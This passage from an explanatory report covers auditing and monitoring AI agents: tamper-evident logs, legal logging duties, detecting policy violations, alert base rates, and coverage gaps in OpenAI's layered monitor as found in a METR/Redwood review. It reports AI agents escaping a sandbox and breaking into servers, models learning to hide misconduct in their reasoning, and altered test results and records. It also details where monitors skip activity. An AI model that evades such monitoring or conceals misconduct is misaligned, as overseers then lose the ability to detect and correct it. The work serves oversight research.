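The ministry already has a second record of this kind in its file store's log. If the agent's transcript omits the draft budget, that log will still show that the analyst's account opened it, but not whether the agent or the analyst was using the account. Giving the agent a separate account and including a session number in both records would show who opened the file and in which session. Matching individual entries is also a stricter test than comparing totals, since one missing entry and one invented entry leave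 the total unchanged.

Dai and colleagues measured how well such comparisons work. They ran each harness in a sandbox that logged all traffic with the model, every program started and every file changed. A checking program then searched for events that appeared in only one of the two accounts. In their strictest test, with rules fixed in advance, the checker found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms about altered or invented text in 84 clean records. In an earlier set, a language model that read records without the second account recognised 49% of altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals.

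It also matters where the second record is made. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result as the harness's record. The sandbox's log of programs revealed the change in all 11 relevant runs because it had stored the test's original failure code. It did not store the test's detailed output, so it would not have revealed a change there.

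Records that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote them seem to be rare. Dai and colleagues used a language model to assess the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps such a record. A check with a second model also found no framework that fully met the standard.

### What the law requires

The main legal duty to keep such records comes from Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao and colleagues, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. An agent that summarises spending tables would probably not be high-risk, but one that assesses applications for public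 benefits might be.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German technical association, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and major changes to the system, monitoring it after release, and helping user organisations supervise its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. They include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, as Zhao and colleagues point out, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A log could therefore meet the legal duty and still not show whether the ministry's email rule was followed.

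The technical standards meant to fill in the detail are unfinished. Zhao and colleagues report that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, entered the vote on its final draft (stage 50.20) on 28 August 2026, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft. A European standard intended to support Article 12 is further behind. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply.

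An earlier draft of the international standard called for logging timestamps, error details, the component's identity and, where privacy allows, the user's identity. It also called for logging when a person intervenes, but set no fixed format for entries. VDE's summary mentions no requirement to link an approval to the exact action it covered.

### Cost and privacy

Fuller logs need little computing time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for each hash-chained event. At that size, a run with a thousand events needs about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day need about half a terabyte, not counting the contents of files and messages. In Nian and colleagues' tests of their own software, checking each tool call and writing a signed record took a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Sending the user a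 signed hash after every record, as Hua and colleagues propose, added 49 milliseconds per call in one harness, or about 1.3% of the time the agent normally took. Keeping a second record to check the first takes more space. Dai and colleagues' second record was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, although they estimate that 1.08 times would have been enough.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with full records. If the ministry logs every tool result, its log will contain a copy of the draft budget, and anyone who can search the log can read the budget. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, encrypting sensitive fields and storing hashes instead of contents, but they acknowledge they have not established which of these methods preserve enough evidence for an audit.

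A hash would let an auditor check whether the agent attached the draft budget to an email, and the record would not need to hold a second copy of the draft. But a hash identifies only an exact copy, so it would not help if the agent had pasted a single figure into the message. Hashes also give little protection to short or predictable values. Someone who has the plain hash of a salary can find the salary by hashing plausible amounts until one matches.

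*aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old records after a set period and keeps the rest of each entry. The chain still passes its check because the system calculated it from hashes of the contents, not from the encrypted text. An auditor could still confirm that the agent sent a file and that the gate allowed it, but could no longer open the file to judge whether it fell within the task scope. The ministry would therefore have to keep and protect the contents for at least as long as it expects a violation to go unnoticed.

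## Recognising a violation in the record

Even with a complete record of its agents' actions, the finance ministry still has to find the violations. An auditor or a program can compare each action with a written rule, search for unusual behaviour, or look for a legitimate reason behind each action. A language model can also read the transcripts and judge them. These methods rely on different evidence, so one may catch violations that another misses.

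### Written rules and unusual behaviour

A program with a complete list of approvals can determine without judgement whether an email broke the ministry's rule on outgoing files. Other rules only identify cases worth checking. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines personnel data with activity reports from a hospital group's patient records to flag staff who open the record of a co-worker, relative, neighbour or VIP. A nurse may have a good reason to open her neighbour's record if the neighbour is on her ward, so a match doesn't establish a violation. Hospitals often use such rules, but Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* that researchers have done little to test how well they find improper access.

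Rules also miss kinds of violation that nobody anticipated. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, distinguishes signature detection, which looks for predetermined patterns, from anomaly detection, in which a program learns what is normal for a user or machine and flags anything unusual. Anomaly detection could catch new attacks, as well as misuse of legitimate privileges that would be hard to describe in a rule.

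The ministry's agent misuses a legitimate privilege when it opens the draft budget with a valid credential. But if it has done so every Monday since the ministry began using it, an anomaly detector would classify this as normal, and the agent's first read of a new set of published tables as unusual. Axelsson also warns that an attacker can gradually train such a detector to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

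### Looking for a legitimate reason

In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) looked for a reason behind every access to hospital records instead of describing improper accesses. They treated any access they couldn't explain as potentially suspicious. The reason is often in the hospital's own database. For example, if Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointments table explains why he opened her record.

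An explanation can be defined as a path through the database from the patient to the user who opened the record. For example, "Alice had an appointment with somebody" doesn't explain why Dr Dave opened her record, because the path doesn't reach him. A template is a database query that describes one type of path, so it can explain thousands of accesses.

Fabbri and LeFevre tested the idea on a one-week log from the University of Michigan Health System, which recorded about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. They began with four simple templates: the user had an appointment with the patient, had a visit with the patient, had written a document about the patient, or had opened the record before. Together, the templates explained 90% of all accesses.

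Repeat accesses made up most of that figure, and they are weak evidence that someone had a good reason to open the record. If a nurse opens her neighbour's record out of curiosity, that first look "explains" every later one. The other three templates explained only 11% of first accesses. About 75% of first accesses involved a patient with some recorded event, but that entry usually named the doctor in charge and not the nurses working with them.

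To fill this gap, Fabbri and LeFevre inferred who worked together from the access log. Each patient whose record *n* people had opened added 1/*n*² to the link between any two of them, so users with more patients in common had stronger links. A clustering program then divided the users into groups. One was recognisably the cancer centre, and another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students training there that week. A nurse's access now counted as explained if a doctor in her group had an appointment with the patient. With groups learned from the first six days, the templates explained over 94% of accesses on the seventh.

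First accesses remained harder to explain. After Fabbri and LeFevre added records of lab tests, medication and X-rays, direct links explained 34% of first accesses on the seventh day, and links through groups explained 73%. They had also mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random user with a random patient. The looser templates explained more of these fake accesses too. With the broadest inferred groups, about 93% of the explained accesses were real when Fabbri and LeFevre used only the original data, compared with 66% when they added the extra records.

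Random pairs are much easier to detect than real snooping. Only about 3 in 10,000 of the possible pairs of users and patients appeared in the log, so the user and patient in a random pair rarely have anything in common. A curious employee might look up a colleague who is being treated in the employee's own department, and a group template would explain that access. The study had no confirmed cases of misuse, so recall for real violations is unknown.

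The number of accesses left to review is also large. If 6% of a week's accesses had no explanation, a compliance office would have 270,000 to examine. Many would be legitimate accesses whose reasons the database doesn't record, such as those by nurses who help with drips across the hospital. *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2012) later used patients' diagnoses to explain more accesses. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), a slide promoting a commercial version, claims that the product filters out 95–99% of accesses. Even at 99%, 45,000 accesses a week would remain in a log of that size.

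For an AI agent, the user's request can supply the reason for an access. The analyst's request for a summary of published spending explains why the agent opened the published tables, but nothing similar explains why it opened the draft budget. The ministry could therefore flag that access even without a rule against opening the draft. However, agents also list folders and open files to find out what they contain. A template loose enough to explain those steps, such as "the file was in the same folder as one the agent needed", would also explain opening the draft.

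### Having a model read the transcript

A language model can judge cases that depend on what a request means, such as "clean up old branches". It can also use evidence from after the action. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes models that review real conversations for user reactions that suggest something went wrong. In the branches case, the user might object to the deletion.

A reviewer model can still misread a transcript, and its judgement depends partly on what the agent wrote. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this "monitorability". A model that plans to cheat is easier to catch if it says so in its reasoning.

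Training can destroy evidence of misconduct in a model's reasoning. A model that earns a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of avoiding it, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags something during training. The company also says its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

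### When the transcript lacks the decisive fact

A user asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder contains an employee handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the agent shares all three. The reference sheet, which someone had put in the folder temporarily, contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may read, but nothing in the transcript looks wrong.

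This example comes from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026). A policy-invisible violation is an action that the user requested and that makes sense in the conversation, but that breaks a policy that depends on facts missing from the tool results. Other examples include emailing a lawyer whose contract has ended and deleting a routine-looking email thread needed for a court case.

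Wu and Gong wrote 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones and ran five models on each. Human reviewers found 304 violations in the 600 transcripts. A simple program that searched the visible content for warning signs, such as sums of money or the word "salary", flagged 122 of the violations (40%). This program was not meant to represent commercial products. A second program, Sentinel, also had access to the hidden facts and flagged 267 (88%), with five false alarms.

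Sentinel gets the facts from a *world model*, a structured description of the organisation. It lists people, documents, projects and groups, their attributes, the relationships between them, and the policy rules. Let V be a set of violations, F(v) the facts needed to recognise violation v, and Facts(W) the facts in world model W. World-model coverage is the share of violations for which W contains every necessary fact:

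Coverage(W, V) = |{v ∈ V : F(v) ⊆ Facts(W)}| / |V|

A violation counts as covered only if the world model contains every fact needed to recognise it. Recognising the onboarding violation requires both the file's restriction and David Liu's role. If a world model had an independent 50% chance of containing each fact, it would contain both 25% of the time. Wu and Gong conclude that recall cannot exceed coverage. This is true of any program that flags only violations it can establish, but a program that guesses could have higher recall.

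To measure the effect of missing facts, they removed people, documents and other entities at random, with 50 trials at each level.

| Entities kept | Average recall | Lowest and highest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% in every trial |
| 90% | 86.8% | 65.0% to 100.0% |
| 70% | 68.9% | 45.0% to 93.3% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 28.3% to 78.3% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 20.0% to 43.3% |
| 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% in every trial |

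The first column gives the share of entities kept, which is not quite the coverage in the formula. Recall was still 20% with no entities left because some checks need only information about where the session began. The wide ranges show that some facts matter far more than others. Removing the best-connected outside contact lowered recall by 23.3 percentage points. Removing the internal/external label from every entity lowered recall to 40%.

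The 100% in the top row comes from cases that Wu and Gong designed alongside Sentinel's rules. On the human-labelled transcripts, Sentinel missed 37 of 304 violations even with complete coverage. Thirteen of these occurred in supposedly safe cases where an agent did something unexpected. In another 10, Sentinel asked for clarification instead of blocking the action, which Wu and Gong counted as a miss.

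Missing data had the opposite effect on Fabbri and LeFevre's method, which raised a false alarm when the hospital database lacked the appointment that would have explained a proper access. Sentinel missed violations when its world model lacked a label, but its false alarms stayed at zero at every level in the table. An organisation with incomplete records can therefore choose which kind of error to risk by deciding whether to flag or clear actions by default.

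An auditor needs the version of the policy that applied when the agent acted, and also the facts as they stood then, such as whether the draft budget was still unpublished.

### When each step complies

An agent that buys office supplies may spend up to $100 on a single purchase without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90.

| Purchase | Amount | Within the $100 limit? | Total so far | Within the $250 limit? |
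|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $90 | Yes | $90 | Yes |
| Second | $90 | Yes | $180 | Yes |
| Third | $90 | Yes | $270 | No |

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) uses this example to show how a series of actions can break a policy even when every step passes its own check. A check that examines one purchase at a time will always miss the violation, however accurate it is, because the third purchase looks exactly like the first. Either a gate or a monitor could catch the violation by keeping a running total.

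The total must also cover all of the agent's purchases. If the agent buys through two accounts and the log treats them as different buyers, the log may show totals of $180 and $90, each within the limit, even if the combined $270 exceeds it.

In another case, an insurer must refer a customer to a manager if the customer's losses over five years exceed $250,000. An agent finds losses of $210,000, and the check passes. A later document adds $75,000, but nothing checks the new total of $285,000. An auditor can find this violation by applying the same rule to the final figure.

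Some violations can't be found this way because the evidence no longer exists. Suppose the insurer must escalate any application with three or more material exceptions to its guidelines, and an agent finds four. One later step treats two addresses as the same property, another removes a loss as a duplicate, and a third drops a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. Each step removes one exception, so the final check counts only one and doesn't escalate the application.

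Whether this was a violation depends on the three removals. Kurady and colleagues say that correcting a plain error is legitimate, and the address and the duplicate might both be plain errors. An auditor who has the original four exceptions can examine each decision. But if the steps deleted the exceptions instead of marking them as resolved, the record would be identical to that of an application that had only one exception from the start. No reviewer could then detect a violation from the record, because any method of examining it would give both applications the same verdict, even if only one of them should have been escalated.

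A series of summaries can also lose evidence, even when each one is faithful to the text before it. In another example, a loss of $180,000 "under investigation" becomes a loss of $180,000. The figure is still correct, but the underwriter who reads the last summary has no reason to ask about the investigation. AI agents can lose evidence in a similar way when their harness condenses a long conversation.

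Kurady and colleagues propose keeping the original evidence and recalculating every total from it. This works well for sums of money but less well for judgements such as whether an exception is material. If one language model makes a judgement and a similar one reviews it, both may make the same mistake. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how common these violations are or how many the proposed system would find.

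### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the ministry's agents run a million sessions in a year, and 100 contain a violation. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.4%. It flags 90 of those 100 sessions, along with 0.4% of the other 999,900, or about 4,000. Only 90 of the roughly 4,090 alerts, about 2.2%, are real violations. A security officer who spent ten minutes on each alert would need about 680 hours to review them all.

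Axelsson traced this problem to the *base rate*, which is how common violations are to begin with. Let p be the share of sessions that contain a violation, R the recall and F the false positive rate. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alerts that are real is

P(violation | alert) = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

When p is tiny, the false positive rate F affects the share of alerts that are real far more than the recall R does. If the ministry's monitor had perfect recall, that share would rise only from 2.2% to 2.4%. Reducing the false positive rate from 0.4% to about 0.009% would make half the alerts real, with recall unchanged.

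In Axelsson's example, a small computer network produces a million audit records a day, and two intrusions affect ten records each. If a detector flagged all 20 of those records, two-thirds of its alarms would be real if it also flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, but only 2% would be real if it flagged one in 1,000.

The false positive rate must also apply to the same unit as the count. Suppose the ministry's 0.4% applied to each tool call, and each session had 50 calls. If the errors were independent, a harmless session would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.996⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm, and the monitor would wrongly flag about 180,000 sessions instead of 4,000.

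Of the sessions without an alert, 99.999% contain no violation. This figure is high mostly because violations are rare, not because of the monitor, since 99.99% of all sessions contain no violation.

A second stage can remove many false alerts by examining only the sessions the first stage flagged. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones, and a third stage keeps 90% of the remaining real alerts and 10% of the remaining false ones.

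| Alerts left after | Real | False | Share that are real | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 90 | 4,000 | 2.2% | 90% |
| Second stage | 81 | 80 | 50% | 81% |
| Third stage | 73 | 8 | 90% | 73% |

The second stage cuts the officer's work from about 680 hours to 27, but it discards nine real violations. Overall recall is the product of the stages' recalls, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The second stage's error rates must be measured on sessions that the first stage flagged, because those are likely to be the confusing ones. If both stages make similar mistakes, the second might keep 30% of the false alerts instead of 2%. The officer would then receive 1,200 false alerts alongside the 81 real ones.

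A monitor may raise too many false alarms even if half its alerts are real. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting a system long before half its alarms were false. Officers who start ignoring alerts will miss violations that the monitor correctly flagged, which reduces recall again.

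### The layers of OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI's monitor for its most advanced models also has several stages. The early stages use little computing power, and the later ones use more on the cases that reach them. Diario TI reports that OpenAI described the system on 29 October 2026 and had expanded it after its agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

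The first layer consists of *activation probes*, small classifiers that search for worrying patterns in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. OpenAI adjusts the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. The probes pass on everything they flag. They also pass on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag, because OpenAI is still assessing whether they catch unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. If the probes caught 80% of violations, the random sample would raise the share passed on to only 81%, so it is mainly useful for showing what the probes miss.

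Some activity skips the probes and goes straight to the second layer. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, this applies to OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and to the reinforcement learning runs in which its most advanced models learn from rewards.

The second layer is a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, with the same context the agent had when it acted. For activity that skips the probes, this model runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. It passes suspicious cases to the third layer.

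The third layer is an investigating agent that can read the earlier transcripts, reconstruct the sequence of events and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses a security investigator to look for incidents that may require someone to intervene, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, and an alignment investigator to look for behaviour worth studying. Sensitive work has a fourth layer, an automated investigation that compares the transcript with network logs and other system data to determine whether to alert a person.

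The investigating agent could use the full history to find violations that build up over many steps, and the network logs to find facts missing from the transcript. But the later layers examine only what the earlier ones pass on. If an agent's recent steps look harmless and only its full history reveals a violation, the model reviewer may clear the case before the investigating agent examines it. OpenAI's description gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate how many violations the earlier layers miss.

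False alarms also limit who receives an alert and when. OpenAI alerts staff at any hour only about the training of its most advanced models. It restricts alerts from most other activity to working hours and has turned them off for internal Codex traffic. It is developing a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

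## Measuring how much activity is monitored

A monitor can flag only the activity it examines, however many layers it has. Its coverage is the share of a stated body of activity that it examines, and a coverage figure is meaningless without that denominator. "We monitor 99%" could refer to computers, sessions or individual tool calls, and the same monitor could cover 99% of computers but only 20% of tool calls.

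### Choosing what to count

The simplest way to measure coverage is to count the systems that send records to the monitor. If 19 of the finance ministry's 20 systems do, coverage is 95%. This figure doesn't account for how important each system is, and the one left out might be the file store that holds the draft budget.

A log source is one stream of records, such as a file store's list of opened files or a mail server's list of deliveries. Counting log sources is more exact than counting systems, because a system may keep several logs and send only one to the monitor. However, a source may count as connected even if it stopped sending entries a month ago or its entries omit file names.

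Security teams also measure coverage as the share of relevant attack techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue for which they have a detection rule. If the ministry has rules for 150 of 200 relevant techniques, its coverage is 75%. This figure doesn't measure how much of the agents' activity the monitor examines. A technique counts as covered if it has one rule, even if that rule recognises only one of several ways to carry it out. ATT&CK coverage is also a poor guide to how well the monitor detects violations of task scope. The catalogue includes collecting files from a shared drive, but the ministry's agents do this all day with permission, and opening the draft budget outside the scope of their task looks much the same.

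Sessions, actions and model traffic all measure the activity itself, but they can give very different results. Suppose the ministry's agents run 10,000 sessions in a month. The monitor examines 9,900 of them, all short jobs such as summarising a table. The other 100 are overnight maintenance jobs that an engineer starts from her own script, which sends nothing to the monitor. A short job has 10 tool calls and uses 20,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. A maintenance job has 1,000 tool calls and uses a million tokens.

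The ministry classes an action as risky if it deletes something, changes a live system or sends data outside. The short sessions contain 500 risky actions in total, and the long ones contain 2,000.

| What the ministry counts | Total | In examined sessions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |
| Model traffic (tokens) | 298 million | 198 million | 66% |
| Tool calls | 199,000 | 99,000 | 50% |
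| Risky actions | 2,500 | 500 | 20% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because unmonitored activity is rarely a random sample. Gaps in monitoring tend to appear where someone uses a homemade tool, a new system or an unusual route, and the work done there may be unusual too.

Monitoring harmless activity can also inflate the figure. If the ministry added 90,000 monitored sessions in which an agent only checked whether a web page had changed, its session coverage would rise to 99.9%, but the same 2,000 risky actions would go unexamined.

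The best denominator depends on the permission. For the ministry's rule on emailing files to outsiders, it is the number of outgoing emails with attachments, which the mail gateway can count. A denominator for task scope is harder to choose, because almost any action can fall outside a task. The ministry could report coverage of all tool calls and give separate figures for the kinds of calls that would do the most damage.

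### Eligible, examined and completed

A tool call is *eligible* for monitoring if the ministry has set up its systems to send it to the monitor. A software fault may still lose the call, or an overloaded monitor may drop it, which engineers call load shedding. Even if the call gets through, the examination may end in an error before the monitor reaches a verdict.

Suppose the agents make 10,000 tool calls in a day. Of these, 9,000 are eligible, 8,000 reach the monitor, and 7,920 examinations finish without error. The share of all calls with a completed examination is

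9,000/10,000 × 8,000/9,000 × 7,920/8,000 = 0.90 × 0.889 × 0.99 = 79.2%

About a fifth of the calls never received a verdict. The ministry could truthfully report that 90% of calls are eligible or that 99% of examinations succeed, but readers could not learn about the missing verdicts from either figure.

If the monitor stores "no alert" whenever an examination fails, those 80 calls look the same as calls it examined and cleared. The ministry should store "not examined" as a separate result so that it can send those calls through the monitor again.

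A completed review may also have covered only part of the material. A reviewer model that receives only the last 20 steps of a 400-step session can return a verdict without reporting an error, even though it never received the analyst's request. The ministry therefore needs to know both whether the monitor finished and what it received.

### Reconciling the monitor with an independent count

An organisation can check its monitor much as accountants check a firm's books against its bank statement. It gets a record of all activity from a source that does not depend on the monitor, compares that record with the monitor's log, and investigates any entries that don't match.

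The ministry could build its count from the systems that carry out the tool calls: the file store, the mail gateway, and the machines that run the agents' commands. This gives 10,000 calls. The monitor's log contains 8,000, so 2,000 have no match. The ministry then has to find out why:

- 1,000 came from the engineer's script, which nobody had connected to the monitor.
- 1,000 were eligible, but the monitor dropped them during the busiest hour of the day.

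Someone has to connect the script, while the dropped calls require more computing power or a queue that holds them until the monitor is free. The ministry should count a missing call as unexamined until it can explain why the call is missing.

The result depends on counting the total independently of the monitoring system. If the ministry had taken its total from the program that forwards calls to the monitor, the engineer's script would have been missing from the total as well as from the monitor's log. The total would have been 9,000, and coverage would have appeared to be 89% instead of 80%. Calculating coverage from a list of approved agents has the same weakness, because an unregistered agent is missing from both the list and the monitor's log.

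Calls that appear in the monitor's log but not in the independent count are useful too. If there are 30 of them, either the monitor has recorded some calls twice or the count is incomplete. If the count is incomplete, the true total is above 10,000 and coverage is lower than it seemed.

The two records also take time to match. OpenAI is moving towards checking its internal coding agents and the training runs of its most advanced models at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit. With checks up to 30 minutes apart, comparing the records after five minutes would show gaps that later close. But if the organisation deletes its logs after a few weeks, waiting too long could make the comparison impossible.

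### OpenAI's coverage from March to July 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic went unmonitored, and that this traffic came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee each from the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined the same system from 21 July to 11 August. The two had access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and monitor settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' model use OpenAI monitored. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, though OpenAI was already changing it.

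Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), an article on a site that tracks AI incidents, gives the most detailed account of the estimates. The estimates cover traffic through the Responses API, which programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models, and include only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5.

| Source and period | Denominator | Share | What the share measures |
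|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Internal coding-agent traffic | More than 99.9% | Within the monitor's coverage |
| METR, up to 21 July | Internal Codex traffic | 99.2% | Eligible |
| METR, up to 21 July | All internal agent traffic, including Codex | About 75% to 94% | Eligible |
| METR, May to July | Eligible internal Codex traffic | Roughly 90% | Examined |

The last row follows from METR's estimate that about 10% of eligible Codex traffic probably went unexamined. The monitor skipped the points where an agent condensed its earlier work to save space. OpenAI's staff had noticed this before the exercise and fixed it partway through.

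The range of 75% to 94% is so much lower than OpenAI's figure for March because its denominator includes agents other than Codex. These agents must account for most of the ineligible traffic. If Codex made up half of the total traffic, for example, only about 51% to 89% of the other half would have been eligible. OpenAI's March claim concerned coding agents, so a low figure for other agents does not contradict it.

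For Codex itself, the denominators are much closer, but METR estimated the ineligible share at 0.8%, at least eight times the share OpenAI had reported in March. METR counted only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, whereas OpenAI's monitor in March ran on the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking. The difference in dates may explain the gap, since four months of new models and tools could have created routes that nobody had yet connected to the monitor.

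The unexamined 10% is harder to reconcile with the March claim. OpenAI attributed its 0.1% to unusual set-ups, so it had probably counted only traffic that never went to the monitor. It would then have missed eligible traffic that the monitor skipped. METR's estimate starts in May, so it can't be used to determine whether the monitor was already skipping traffic in March. If it was, OpenAI's figure was about a hundred times too low as a measure of unexamined traffic. If the problem began later, the figure may have been right when OpenAI published it but badly out of date two months later.

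METR also learned that the monitor seemed to return errors on less than 0.2% of requests. Combining the three estimates gives a rough figure for completed examinations of Codex traffic between May and July:

0.992 × 0.90 × 0.998 ≈ 89%

Ineligible traffic and errors together account for about one percentage point of the missing 11, and skipped traffic accounts for the rest. This breakdown is approximate because the three numbers may not cover exactly the same traffic or period.

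An agent condenses its work only when a session has grown long, so the skipped traffic came from longer sessions. If those sessions contained more than their share of the risky actions, as in the ministry's case, the monitor examined less than 89% of the risky actions. METR's estimates are shares of traffic, so they don't measure what share of risky actions the monitor examined. Bot Mutiny reports that the monitor received everything the agent had received, with a few minor exceptions, so it had the full context for most of the traffic it examined.

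All the estimates are uncertain. OpenAI had not logged the data METR needed to calculate exactly how much traffic was skipped. METR also described "substantial uncertainty in both directions" for the range of 75% to 94%. It left out agents that used an internal service for research, because it could not work out how much traffic that service carried. If the service carried a quarter as much traffic as METR counted, the range would fall to 60% to 75% with none of that traffic eligible, or rise to 80% to 95% with all of it eligible.

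*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning training runs when the review began, although Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI told METR it had monitored some of them between March and June. OpenAI also had no such monitors running on the evaluations in which the Hugging Face attack began, so a high figure for Codex gave no assurance about those evaluations.

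### What OpenAI claimed in October

OpenAI described its expanded system on 29 October 2026, in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company now monitors:

- every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra;
- all internal Codex traffic;
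- most workloads, including training and evaluations, of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

These claims cover the two largest gaps in the earlier system, training and evaluations, at least for the strongest models. But "every run" describes only the share of runs monitored. A monitor could examine part of every run and still miss many actions, just as OpenAI's monitor skipped some traffic in Codex sessions that it otherwise examined. Similarly, the claim about all Codex traffic could mean either that all of it is eligible for monitoring or that the monitor has examined all of it.

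"Most workloads" is even vaguer. METR's range of 75% to 94% for July already counts as "most", so the October wording does not show that coverage of these models has improved. It may well have, particularly if the new figure includes training runs that the old system left out. A percentage with a stated denominator would show whether it did.

How closely OpenAI examines the activity also varies. Codex traffic and the most advanced training runs go directly to a model that reviews the transcript. Other activity first goes through the activation probes, which pass on what they flag along with a random 5% of the rest. If the probes flagged 1% of this other activity, the reviewer model would read only about 6% of it, but OpenAI could still say that it monitors all of it because the probes run on everything.

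Coverage of customers' activity is narrower. OpenAI has a version of the system for tool use by models above its critical cybersecurity threshold. Diario TI reports that this version covers requests with tools through the Responses API but not through Chat Completions, another interface to the models. OpenAI also honours agreements not to retain some customers' data, which can limit the context available to the monitor. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that findings from internal use may not generalise, because they reflect the way its own researchers work.

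OpenAI checks the system itself and lists audits of current internal traffic among its methods. METR and Redwood's exercise cannot confirm the October claims, because it examined the system before the expansion and, as Bot Mutiny notes, did not establish the new system's coverage. The exercise also found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched most of them, but METR has not evaluated the fixes.

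The terms of the exercise limited what the public could learn from it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI remove sensitive details. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. METR says it stands by every finding in the summary, so outsiders can treat the estimates as METR's own, but they cannot repeat the calculations.

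### Other developers

METR has also examined monitoring at other companies, but the published results are hard to compare with OpenAI's figures. In a three-week exercise at Anthropic, completed by March, a METR staff member tested some of the company's internal agent monitoring and security systems (METR, 2026), so the results do not give a coverage figure for the whole company. The exercise also produced examples of covert attacks by agents and a small test set of attack ideas. These could help Anthropic measure how well a monitor recognises attacks, but not how much activity it receives.

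METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, which allows an evaluator to study how the models behave. To measure what share of agent activity is monitored, an evaluator would also need records of each company's agent traffic and of what its monitor examined, preferably with the same denominator at all four companies.

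In a stress test of Anthropic's Claude Code by Ji and colleagues, 63% of the actions that would change something reached auto mode's classifier. This figure is related to monitoring coverage, but it measures the coverage of a gate on artificial tasks.

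## Estimating the violations nobody detected

An organisation can check its monitoring coverage against an independent count of activity, but nobody keeps an independent count of violations. When a monitor misses a violation, it stores the same "no alert" result as it does for a harmless session, so its records don't show which sessions contained missed violations.

If a monitor detects D violations and misses M, then

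recall = D / (D + M)

The finance ministry knows how many violations its monitor detected (D) but not how many it missed (M). If the monitor detected 45 and missed 5, its recall is 90%. If it missed 955, its recall is 4.5%. The alerts would be identical either way, so the ministry needs other evidence to estimate M. It can plant violations, examine a random sample closely, compare the monitor with a second detector, or replay a past incident.

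### Planting known violations

Seeding means inserting known violations and counting how many the monitor flags. Hardware engineers have long used a version called fault injection, in which they flip a bit in memory or hold a wire at a fixed value, then check whether the system reports the fault. The share of injected dangerous faults it reports is an estimate of its diagnostic coverage.

If the ministry plants s violations and the monitor flags f of them, the estimated recall is f/s. Dividing the number of real violations detected by this recall gives an estimate of the total:

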